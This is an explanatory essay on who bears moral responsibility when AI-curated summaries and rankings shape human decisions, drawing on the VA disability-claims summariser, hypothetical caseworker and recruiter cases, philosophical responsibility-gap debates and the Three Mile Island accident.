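# Moral responsibility when AI-curated information shapes a human's formal decision

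## What counts as an AI-curated decision, and what blame requires

Hiring an applicant, denying an insurance claim and ordering a military strike are formal decisions that take effect only when an authorised human approves them. Increasingly, before that person decides, an AI system shortens the file, sorts the candidates or puts a suggestion at the top of the screen. When the decision turns out badly, people who ask who was responsible may want to know who deserves moral blame or who is legally liable. Psychologists study a different question, which is whom people actually blame.

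In a hypothetical AI-curated decision, a caseworker in a benefits office has about ten minutes to review the 300-page file of someone who receives disability payments, because the agency expects 45 files a day. An AI system has reduced the file to a two-page summary, leaving out a letter in which a hospital specialist wrote that the claimant's condition had worsened. Nothing in the summary indicates that the letter exists. The caseworker reads the summary, finds no recent evidence of serious impairment, and approves a cut to the payments.

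The caseworker is the signer, the person whose approval gives the decision its effect. The agency is the deployer because it put the system into use and set the quota of 45 files. The software company that built the summariser is the designer because it chose the system's objective, training data and cut-off length. Those choices produced a curation policy, the rule, written or unwritten, by which a system selects, ranks, shows or withholds information for the signer. The company trained the system to keep the kinds of page that earlier caseworkers had cited in their decisions. They mostly cited standard forms, so a free-form letter scored low.

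A close example of an AI-curated decision comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In December 2021 it began using software to pull blood-pressure readings and medications from veterans' records and compile them into a summary sheet for the employee who rates the disability. VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed 60 of the claims processed this way. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) lists missing readings and medications, as well as readings that did not show whether they came from an emergency-room visit. Sixteen of the 60 decisions contained errors, but the reviewers traced these mainly to guidance that the project office had given its staff. The review is therefore good evidence that summaries omit information, but weak evidence of how often the omissions change a decision. The tool now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes,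 according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. VA told The War Horse that it had improved the system and that the inspector general signed off on the progress in December 2025. A former rater who left in May 2025 described the tool as hit or miss.

### Four ways to shape a decision before anyone makes it

A system can select facts, as the summariser did. It can rank options, so that the caseworker's screen lists "reduce", "stop", "keep" and "order a new examination" by score. It can recommend one of them. It can also remove options, for instance by leaving "order a new examination" off the menu. Real products combine these functions, and the functions overlap, because a ranked list that stops at the tenth entry also removes everything below it.

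In *Owning Decisions*, the philosopher Jannik Zeiser (2024) uses a coarser division between prescriptive systems, which suggest a course of action, and descriptive ones, which only supply information. The summary sheet is descriptive, and VA wrote in its inventory of AI uses that the tool "is not intended to replace trained claims processors" (quoted in Government Executive, 2026). VA also planned a prescriptive tool, which would have proposed a disability rating for staff to approve, but it told The War Horse that it has paused that tool indefinitely.

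A descriptive tool leaves the human more in charge in one way, since nobody has told the signer what to do, but selecting facts is the influence a signer is least likely to notice. A signer can see a recommendation and disagree with it. A ranking shows its lower entries, at least down to where it stops. A missing option is harder to spot, though a trained caseworker knows which outcomes the rules allow and may wonder why one is missing. But a caseworker can't know from training which letters this claimant's doctors have written. That information was only in the file, and the signer had the summary in place of the file.

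An experiment by Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, shows how little people notice that they are missing information. They asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and a neutral point. The rest read only one side's three arguments and the neutral point. People with about half the facts rated their information as just as adequate, and themselves as just as competent to decide, as those who had read both sides. They were also more confident, at 71 on a 100-point scale against 65. Compared with those who had read both sides, support for merging was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the case for it and 32 points lower among people who read only the case against. When some of these one-sided readers later read the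 missing half, their support for merging moved to about the same level as that of people who had read both sides from the start.

These were online volunteers with no reason to suspect a gap. A caseworker knows that two pages cannot hold everything in 300, and ought to be warier. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes earlier research showing that cueing people to think about missing information reduces the error. VA's sheets carry such a cue, a note that the system does not check every source. But because the same note appears on every sheet, it doesn't help a caseworker tell which file is missing information. Even reviewers whose job was to check the sheets had trouble. An internal VA review reported 100 percent accuracy for sheets that VA OIG found deficient, and a contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined.

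A second AI system could check the first one's work, but it may miss what was left out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes of the kind that AI "scribes" draft from consultations. In published audits of such notes, omissions make up between 54% and 86% of all errors. The researchers planted one error per note, had language models compare each note with the transcript, and measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the correct version, where chance is 0.5. Across eight designs, the models reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers suggest this is because an omission "leaves no text to point at". Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive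 of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Humans may do better. In another study the researchers cite, physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. However, those physicians were reviewing the notes, whereas the caseworker was reading in order to decide.

The stakes are similar wherever a formal decision relies on a summary. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that an omission from AI-generated police material could lead to a lesser charge, no charge, or a weak case going ahead, and could later distort a defence lawyer's advice on whether to plead guilty.

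Omissions can also be biased. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of 617 real care records from a London local authority and had language models summarise both. Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, played down women's health needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3, from the same year, showed no difference. A signer who reads one summary cannot detect such a bias. Detecting it requires comparing hundreds of summaries, and the designer and the deployer are the ones in a position to do that.

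### What blame requires

The caseworker's approval helped cause the cut, as did the summary, the quota and the citing habits of earlier caseworkers. Being one of these causes does little to show that the caseworker is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person is causally responsible, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. Legal responsibility is separate and depends on statutes and courts. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything morally wrong, and a person who behaved badly may owe nothing.

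"Responsibility" can also mean a duty. For example, VA OIG notes that employees who get a summary sheet must still review the veteran's records themselves. Whether someone who fails in that duty deserves blame is a separate question, and philosophers usually require two conditions for blame. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what could follow. The control condition is that they could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered to the outcome.

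The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) breaks down the first condition with an example in which John presses a wall button, starting a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks her arm. John seems to be blameworthy for the injury only if he is aware of what he is doing, its moral significance and its possible consequences. Some philosophers add that he must believe he had an alternative. The caseworker knows that the click cuts a payment, that wrongly cutting a payment does harm, and that other buttons exist, but is unaware that this cut is wrong. Such ignorance normally excuses a person unless they are at fault for it. If John mistook the button for a light switch because he threw away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would not excuse him. For the caseworker, the equivalent might be skipping the training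 session on what the summariser tends to leave out.

In a curated decision, a lack of knowledge can remove a person's control even when they are formally free to check the source. The control condition seems easier to meet because the caseworker could have opened the full file. But nobody can read 45 files of 300 pages in a day, so the caseworker needed a reason to pick this file out from the other 44, and the summary contained none.

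Philosophers also dispute whether blame requires that a person could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who acts for his own reasons while a second man, Black, stands ready to force him if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. Suppose, similarly, that whenever a caseworker refuses a cut, the benefits agency passes it to a colleague who always approves. Refusing would then do nothing for the claimant, so the control condition fails, but a caseworker who approved the cut out of indifference would still seem blameworthy. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most influential of its type, ask instead whether the process that led to the act was responsive to reasons. The caseworker in the original example passes that test, since a caseworker who had seen the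 letter would have kept the payment. A person can therefore be fully responsive to reasons and still go wrong because they never learned the decisive one.

### Who is to blame, who can justify it, and whose values were they?

In 1996 Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, accountability and attributability. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued for a third, answerability. A person is accountable for a decision if they are a fair target of blame or sanction for it, and answerable if they can explain and justify it to others. The decision is attributable to them if it expresses their own value judgements. Zeiser treats these as three questions about the same decision.

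If nobody had warned the caseworker that summaries can omit letters, the managers who set the quota seem more to blame for the cut, as does the company if it knew how its system scored free-form letters. But if the caseworker had found missing letters twice that month and had stopped checking anyway, the caseworker would deserve a good share of the blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no one meets the conditions for blame. If the caseworker takes the blame despite having had little control, the caseworker has become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

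The caseworker can justify the decision only in part, by citing the rule on impairment and pointing to the two pages, but cannot explain why the letter was not among them. The company's engineers can perhaps explain the scoring, but they know nothing about the claimant. With newer systems, even the engineers may not be able to explain the scoring. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office, warned Congress that the designers of generative AI may not fully understand how it produces its outputs, and that this could keep users and VA itself from detecting errors.

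An AI system's selection of information may also reflect values that the person signing the decision does not share. Suppose a caseworker believes that a specialist's letter should outweigh a standard form, but the decision reflects the opposite weighting. That weighting came from a training target based on what other people tended to cite, and the company may never have thought about letters at all. Zeiser argues that even purely descriptive systems carry value judgements like this one, because someone had to choose what the system should represent and which data to use. Signers who cannot see those judgements cannot endorse them, and to that extent the decision is less their own.

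The three answers need not be the same person. The caseworker who had stopped checking is to blame for the cut, even though they cannot justify it and reject how the evidence was weighted. Zeiser points to another split, in which a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision.

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability: In Defense of a Unified Account*, rejects the division and holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Smith uses the word slightly differently, to mean being open to a demand for justification, whether or not one can meet it. On this view people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgements about reasons, including many things they failed to notice or do. The caseworker can therefore be answerable for leaving the file closed, since that can reflect a judgement that opening it was not worth the time. Having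 44 others to get through might fully justify that judgement.

Most writers deny that present AI systems, including the summariser, can bear blame. To blame someone is to address a moral demand to them, which has little point if they cannot understand it. On the usual view, these systems do not grasp moral reasons and cannot deserve punishment. A minority disagrees, including Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024). In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, they imagine a self-driving taxi that runs over a man lying in the road because its only goal is profit. They argue that its conduct shows a lack of good will and is blameworthy in the attributability sense, but accept that this does not mean the taxi deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. So even if they are right, a claimant who wants the payment restored and an explanation for its loss still has to go to the caseworker, the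 agency or the company.

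## A recruiter and a ranked list: the responsibility-gap arguments

Zeiser tests his account of responsibility on a recruiter named Susan, who has one job to offer and many applicants. Susan wants a gender balance, though she sometimes puts team spirit or a specialist skill ahead of it. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. She has no time to read every application closely, so software ranks them and recommends the promising ones. Susan understands broadly how the tool works, but she can't see how it weighs experience against education or other skills, or how it treats a commitment to diversity.

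Arguments about blame require a victim, and Zeiser's example has none. Suppose an applicant named Rosa spent two years out of work caring for her father. The software learned from the company's past hires, few of whom had a break in employment, and it ranks Rosa 64th. Susan reads the top ten applications, picks a good candidate and signs the offer. She would have hired Rosa if she had read her application. Nobody set out to penalise carers. Susan is the signer, her company is the deployer, and the firm that built the software is the designer.

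### Two arguments that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with the operating manual. Even a candle has an unwritten one, since everybody knows what a candle does when lit. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that. The manual tells operators what to expect, which gives them control of the device, and responsibility comes with the control. Matthias argues that machines that keep learning while in use break this arrangement:

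1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The operator cannot predict it either, since no manual can list behaviour that the machine has yet to learn.
4. Nobody else has more control over the machine than its maker and its operator.
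5. Therefore, for some of the machine's actions, nobody is responsible.

In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but that proof would not have helped anyone foresee this particular wait.

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom a court should try.

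1. Using a weapon is ethical only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers do not bear it, because they could neither control nor predict the choices of a truly autonomous weapon.
3. The commander does not bear it, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine whom it would attack.
4. The weapon does not bear it, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
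5. Therefore nobody bears it, and using the weapon is unethical.

Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, since ordering artillery fire carries that risk. He thinks a weapon that picks its own targets is different, and compares it to a child soldier. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that the adults in charge don't fully control them, but they understand too little to deserve punishment.

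### What changes when Susan signs

Susan can open any application her software ranks, including the 64th, and the offer has no effect until she approves it. This challenges Matthias's premise that the operator lacks control, and Sparrow's premise that the person in charge did not choose the outcome.

Matthias dismissed this solution in a footnote. Discussing software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, he called it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He wrote that the software was meant for places with no expert, and that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. Hiring software is a counterexample to this last claim, because companies want both the recruiter and the ranking, which saves the recruiter time. But Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information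 than they do, and this does apply to Susan, who has read ten applications while the software has processed all of them.

Sparrow says that human approval would avoid his dilemma until the pace of combat makes approval impractical. He adds that a version of the problem remains whenever the human relies on information from an AI. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marking each object as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong, but he doesn't answer.

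Susan signed the offer, so it isn't true that nobody chose. But her signature doesn't show that she met the knowledge condition for what happened to Rosa, because she could sign without knowing that the ranking treated carers unfairly.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person can be responsible for an act under one description but not under another. Susan made the final decision, so she is plainly responsible for hiring the candidate she chose. But that does not settle whether she is responsible for unfairly rejecting Rosa.

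The designer's position may also differ from the one Matthias described. If the software stopped learning before the company bought it, its makers could have fed it invented applications with and without a career break and compared the ranks. Matthias's premise about unpredictability is therefore weaker for a fixed ranking tool than for a lift that learns every day. But Baum and colleagues warn against expecting too much from such tests. Developers often lack data on traits such as sexual orientation, so they can't easily check for bias related to those traits, and a well-tested system can still go wrong when an applicant has an unusual combination of features.

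### Reasons the signer cannot see

Baum and colleagues argue that a signer often can't be responsible without an explanation of the system's recommendation. Their example is Herbert, a human-resources manager whose software recommends excluding April, a Black applicant, because of a bias against Black women. A trustworthy body has accredited the software, so Herbert reasonably believes it has no such bias. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he fails the knowledge condition for the discrimination and is not to blame for it.

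Even an indirect explanation could change that. The software might have relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode rather than her race. If Herbert saw that list, he might notice that the university is historically Black and the postcode covers a mainly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how applicants with otherwise similar profiles had fared. If he signed anyway, he would be a much better candidate for blame.

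The problem is worse when the signer and the system disagree. In another version of the story, Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and places April among his best three, but the software leaves her out of its top three. She has good grades from Yale, relevant experience, a foreign language and time spent working abroad. These are good but inconclusive reasons to keep considering her. The software may be biased against her, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. Even if he wanted to harm the company, he couldn't do so reliably, because he doesn't know which choice would hurt it.

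Baum and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for any company that pairs a person with an unexplained recommendation. When the two agree, the recommendation adds nothing. The system might improve the decision when they disagree and the person's own reasons are inconclusive, but then the person no longer knows what they are doing in the sense that responsibility requires. Baum and colleagues accept that if track records exist, Herbert should go with whichever is better, his own or the system's, but they note that a track record is hard to establish for a task like finding the best applicant.

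"Arbitrary" seems to me too strong a description of Herbert's position, since he has options besides trusting one side. He could interview April, or shortlist four people instead of three.

The disagreement argument also doesn't apply to Susan, because she never formed a view of Rosa that could conflict with the ranking. Herbert disagreed with the software only because he had read April's application himself. A signer who reads the top ten of several hundred applications can disagree only about the order of those ten. The simpler point that Susan could not know what her decision did to Rosa still applies.

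As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose reason explanations, which state the considerations that led to a recommendation, as a colleague would. They distinguish normative reasons, the facts that really favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations someone acts on, rightly or wrongly. A person might eat spinach for its iron even though it is a poor source of iron. Since software also makes mistakes, the explanation should report the information that actually produced the output, which is the software's equivalent of motivating reasons. It need not list everything, because people usually give only the one or two reasons that matter most when they explain themselves.

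From an explanation such as "Ranked lower because of a two-year gap in employment," Susan would have learned what she needed to know. But she would have seen it only if the software explained its rejections or its general rule, as well as its top ten. A short explanation also leaves facts out, so whoever decides which reasons are most relevant is again choosing what the signer sees.

### Whose decision was it?

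Zeiser reports that Crompton (2021) doubts whether it is fair to blame users whose psychological biases incline them to rely too heavily on AI, and points out that decision support can make it hard to find any purely human "decision-point". Susan's choice among the ten finalists may not qualify, because the software had picked and ranked them, and the ranking may have influenced how she read them.

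That is true, but it would also be true if a human assistant had sorted the applications. Few decisions in a large organisation begin without somebody else's sorting. With an assistant, Susan could ask why Rosa came 64th, and could blame the assistant for a bad answer. Crompton's point is therefore a reason not to put all the blame on the moment of signing, but it doesn't show that nobody is to blame.

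Zeiser's own argument concerns attributability, whether the decision expresses the signer's values. An attributability gap arises when a tool presupposes values that significantly affect the outcome and that the signer has not endorsed. This can happen even when the software makes no factual errors. The ranking tool counts Rosa's time out of work against her, which Susan would not do, even if its record of that time is accurate to the day. Zeiser borrows a distinction from Baum and colleagues between disagreeing with a system about the facts and disagreeing about what the facts count for. He thinks the second kind of disagreement is the greater threat to ownership of the decision.

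Zeiser considers three ways to close the gap. One is to let Susan endorse the tool's values, which requires that she can find out what they are. If they merely happen to match hers, the decision still doesn't express her judgement. Current explanation methods give her only part of what she needs. A heat map, for example, shows which part of an image influenced a classifier, but not whether that part was a reasonable basis for the classification. He therefore prefers systems simple enough to understand from the outset, where these are possible. Tools that learn from other people's past decisions are especially hard to endorse, because they predict what colleagues would have done without giving the colleagues' reasons.

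If Susan disagrees with the tool, endorsement won't help her. She needs to be able to customise it, for example by setting the weight on career breaks to zero. Zeiser favours tools that let users state or select their values over tools that guess them from users' data, because guessing hides the values again. Customising would have helped Rosa, but only if career breaks were among the adjustable settings. It would equally help a prejudiced recruiter act on their prejudice, and the resulting decisions would be fully attributable to that recruiter but worse. A company has good reason to limit how far its recruiters can adjust such a tool, so some of the values will be the company's and not Susan's.

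The remaining option is to leave values out, so that the software describes applicants and Susan does all the judging. In Zeiser's medical example, a program classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, and doctor and patient still have to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. This option removes the most obvious problem, but it falls short because descriptions carry value judgements too, as the benefits summary did. Instead of a ranking, Susan might get a one-page profile of each applicant with a line for "continuous employment" and none for care work. Rosa would still look like someone who did nothing for two years, even though the profile makes no recommendation.

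How carefully a person handles evidence also reflects their values. A recruiter who checks whether her information disadvantages some applicants shows her values as much as one who prefers team players. If software gathers the information, that part of the work reflects its designers' standards of care. Zeiser concedes that everyone outsources some of this work, for instance by relying on scientific studies they could not check. He concludes that attributability comes in degrees, and that a gap matters more the more we want the individual's judgement in that kind of decision. In hiring for many jobs, we may not want it very much. Rosa's complaint is that the ranking was unfair, and it would have been just as unfair if Susan had endorsed every weight in it.

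### Negligence, roles and shared responsibility

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies to these arguments into those that doubt the gaps exist, those that accept them but see little cause for concern, and those that find them concerning. Köhler and colleagues, who are among the doubters, argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the great majority of supposed gaps. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would, and recklessness means knowingly running an unjustified risk. Neither requires anyone to have predicted the particular harm.

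This covers much of Susan's case. A company that buys ranking software without asking how it treats career breaks has been careless, whether or not it could have foreseen what happened to Rosa. If Susan had noticed that carers never reached her top ten and carried on anyway, she would have been reckless. Nor would ignorance excuse her if it were her own fault. The designer may share the blame if it skipped an obvious test.

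*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a reply for cases where everyone was careful, based on accepted standards. A buyer may tolerate a batch of goods in which 2.5% are defective, and by the same reasoning a cancer-detecting system that is right 97.5% of the time might meet an acceptable standard. Its errors would then be nobody's wrongdoing and would leave no responsibility gap. The reply is harder to use in hiring because a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it has no such error rate to cite.

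Baum and colleagues think something is still missing when nobody is at fault. They compare April with a woman harmed by a natural disaster. Neither can blame anyone, but many people helped to set up the system that harmed April, and it seems just for her to be able to demand an apology and amends from someone. They also argue that a manager who may face blame has an incentive to be careful. Both are reasons to arrange in advance for someone to be in a position to bear responsibility, but they can't make a person blameworthy after the fact. If everyone really did take care, Rosa may be owed an explanation and a fresh look at her application, but not someone to blame.

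Role duties offer another way to fill the gap. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* discusses a nurse who correctly follows guidelines that overlook patients like his. The nurse has done his job, so responsibility goes back to whoever wrote the guidelines. If Susan's company told her to consider only the top ten, the same reasoning leads to the manager who set that rule. It works less well for the low weight on career breaks, which nobody wrote down and the software inferred from old hiring decisions. Someone did choose to train it on those decisions, though, and responsibility could go back to that person.

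Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow in a similar way, arguing that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among the people in it. Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about the commander, arguing that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Companies have hierarchies too, and the head of recruitment, who could have declined to use the software, controlled whether it ranked Rosa at all. But a company's hierarchy usually covers only its own staff, which leaves out the software's designer.

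Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a special gap. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, summarise his view as a pluralist one, on which people routinely assign responsibility in complicated situations. Pet owners, for example, are responsible for damage that their animals cause even when they could neither foresee nor directly control it. By analogy, Susan's company should answer for its software's ranking regardless of what it foresaw. The analogy seems right about who should apologise to Rosa and put things right. But blame usually involves thinking badly of someone, and the analogy gives no reason to think badly of anyone at the company, so that part of the gap remains.

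Bleher and Braun think that responsibility in these cases is spread out rather than missing. In a German hospital, a patient harmed by poor treatment might have claims against the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all three. Adding AI brings in developers and vendors as well. A gap appears when organisations manage this shared responsibility badly and everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with it. In Susan's company, for example, she might trust the human-resources department to have vetted the software, while the department trusts the vendor and the vendor expects recruiters to use their judgement. The company could prevent this by naming, before the first ranking, the person who has to check for unfair patterns.

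Peter Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps should specify more clearly when they occur and explain why anyone ought to worry about them. The first demand is hard to meet in Susan's situation, because once we rule out carelessness by the company, the vendor and Susan herself, the remaining cases may be rare.

Babushkina is less forgiving towards the user. In a paper on AI and reasons for belief, she imagines someone deciding whether to take home an unseen animal because an AI system classified it as probably a dog. The system was trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so it may be relying on the background. She argues that a responsible person evaluates such a reason before acting on it, and that someone who lets their own grasp of the facts erode may be to blame for that, unless another person deceived or forced them. Susan could have asked what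 the ranking was based on, or read a few lower-ranked applications. If she had read five at random from several hundred, she would probably still have missed Rosa's, but over a year of hiring she might have noticed the pattern.

### Welcoming a gap, or volunteering to fill it

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and the person who chooses has to live with that. Handing the choice to a machine can spare people this burden, but only if we accept that nobody is then responsible in the usual way. Susan might face such a choice if two excellent finalists both badly needed the job. Letting software pick between them could spare her the burden, as could tossing a coin. Rosa's case is different because nothing forced anyone to trade her interests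 away, and the ranking gave weight to something Susan would have ignored.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), takes nearly the opposite view of high-stakes decisions. She argues that a person facing life in prison, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their life, and that an AI system cannot provide this even if human experts agree that its answer is correct. Her concern therefore differs from the usual responsibility gap, which opens when a decision goes wrong. She limits the claim to relationships that carry particular duties, such as those of judges to defendants and doctors to patients. A recruiter owes applicants less. Still, if Susan never opened Rosa's application, nobody at the company considered Rosa, even if she was correctly ranked 64th.

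People can also fill a responsibility gap voluntarily. Maximilian Kiener argues that someone can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system caused, even after the event, much as a person can give permission simply by consenting. He rejects the stronger proposal that a commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Lang and colleagues draw on Kiener and Danaher to propose that responsibility in medicine be taken on jointly. They describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate AI system that calls it benign, and the patient dies. They want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each to take on some responsibility for such a death, though strictly speaking none of them may be to blame. They leave open whether the idea suits other fields.

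It could work for hiring if the right party volunteers. Susan can promise Rosa an answer, but she doesn't have one to give. The company can require the vendor to supply the weights, rerun the ranking and reopen the application. An obvious weakness is that a company can decline to volunteer. Rosa is also unlikely to ask, since she won't learn from a rejection email that she came 64th or why.

### Meaningful human control

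A popular approach is to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use adequately understands the system and is willing to take responsibility for how it performs. In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into several, separating gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability.

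The system failed the tracking condition in Rosa's case because it responded to the wrong things. It counted caring for a parent against her, though caring for a parent is no reason to think less of an applicant. Suppose the vendor corrects this, and an analyst in human resources learns how the ranking works and agrees to answer for it. The system now meets both conditions. Susan still can't see the weights, so she signs the next offer without knowing which values produced her top ten.

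Zeiser thinks this happens because the framework does not specify whether the system should track the reasons Susan would act on or the reasons anyone ought to act on. A system that tracks the second kind may treat applicants well while giving Susan little part in the judgement. That is a good outcome for Rosa, and a poor one only if the company or the applicants wanted Susan's judgement in particular.

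Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, makes the same point about a recruiter much like Susan. The paper is a preprint by the founder of a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, so its credibility depends on its argument. Walton's recruiter can override the ranking at any time, and the firm can name her as the person who signed. But the firm configured the software to predict "high performers", and she adopted that idea of merit without examining it. Walton calls the result an answerability gap, because the person who signed never exercised judgement over the criteria behind the decision.

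Walton's remedy is to require a human or institutional author at five points: the purpose of the system, the standards its outputs must meet, the checking of those outputs, their acceptance, and the final form of the decision. Susan handles the last two. Her company could take on the other three by deciding for itself what it means by a good hire, writing that down and testing whether the ranking follows it. This is easier for the signer than Zeiser's remedies, since she doesn't have to understand every weight. It would also have given someone at the company the job of noticing what happened to carers.

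Walton also expects the problem to grow as the software improves. A recruiter whose tool has been right for months has good reason to stop checking it, so she won't be looking when it misjudges someone like Rosa. Walton argues that if nobody has taken responsibility for the earlier decisions by then, it falls "on whoever is least able to refuse it".

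## Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

The responsibility-gap arguments concern harms for which nobody deserves blame, but in practice people usually blame somebody, often whoever was at the controls. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a well-documented example. The operators had to run a reactor they could not see, using lights, gauges and alarms that other people had chosen. They were in much the same position as a caseworker with a two-page summary, although the accident involved no AI and nobody signed anything. The deployer was the utility, Metropolitan Edison. The designers were Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, and Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer.

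### What the control room showed

In a reactor of this type, water circulates through the hot core and carries the heat to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils and drives a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding that second supply stopped. The water around the core heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release some of it, as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its core kept producing some heat. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for the next two hours and 22 minutes.

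A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

Meanwhile, emergency pumps had started up to resupply the steam generators, but a closed valve on each of the two lines blocked the water. The control room panel had a light for each valve, although Elish (2019) writes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that no indicator there showed the valve's position. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it distracted the crew as they tried to work out what else was wrong.

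The most misleading instrument, the water-level gauge on the pressurizer, was accurate. The pressurizer is a connected tank that controls the reactor's pressure. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no gauge to show whether water covered the core, because the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation. The staff instead assumed that the core had enough water if the pressurizer did. But the stuck valve was on top of the pressurizer. As pressure fell, water in the reactor turned to steam, which pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed a rising level there while the core was running short of water.

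About two minutes into the accident, high-pressure pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor, the right response to a leak. But the operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill, because that makes the pressure hard to control. When they saw its water level climb, they shut down one pump and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The pumps that circulated water through the core were shaking because they were moving steam as well as water, and before six o'clock the operators turned those off too. Part of the core melted. The President's Commission concluded that the high-pressure pumps would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them at full flow.

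The operators had clues. Pressure was falling while the pressurizer level rose, which pointed to a leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe was usually close to 200°F because of a small existing leak, so the crew discounted the reading. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator later told investigators that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

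The benefits summary contained no sign that a letter was missing. At Three Mile Island, the decisive readings were available, but nothing in the control room marked them as more important than the rest.

### "Human error" in the press and in the Kemeny report

Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error." Elish quotes it along with an Associated Press story from that spring, which opened by saying that the operators had unintentionally made a small accident much worse because they "could not tell what was happening in the reactor." The story mentioned poor control room design only at the end. That summer, Time's *Human error is to blame* reported that NRC staff had concluded the plant's equipment and emergency procedures would have been adequate if the operators had let them work. The magazine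 expected this to be "some comfort to those who design and build reactors."

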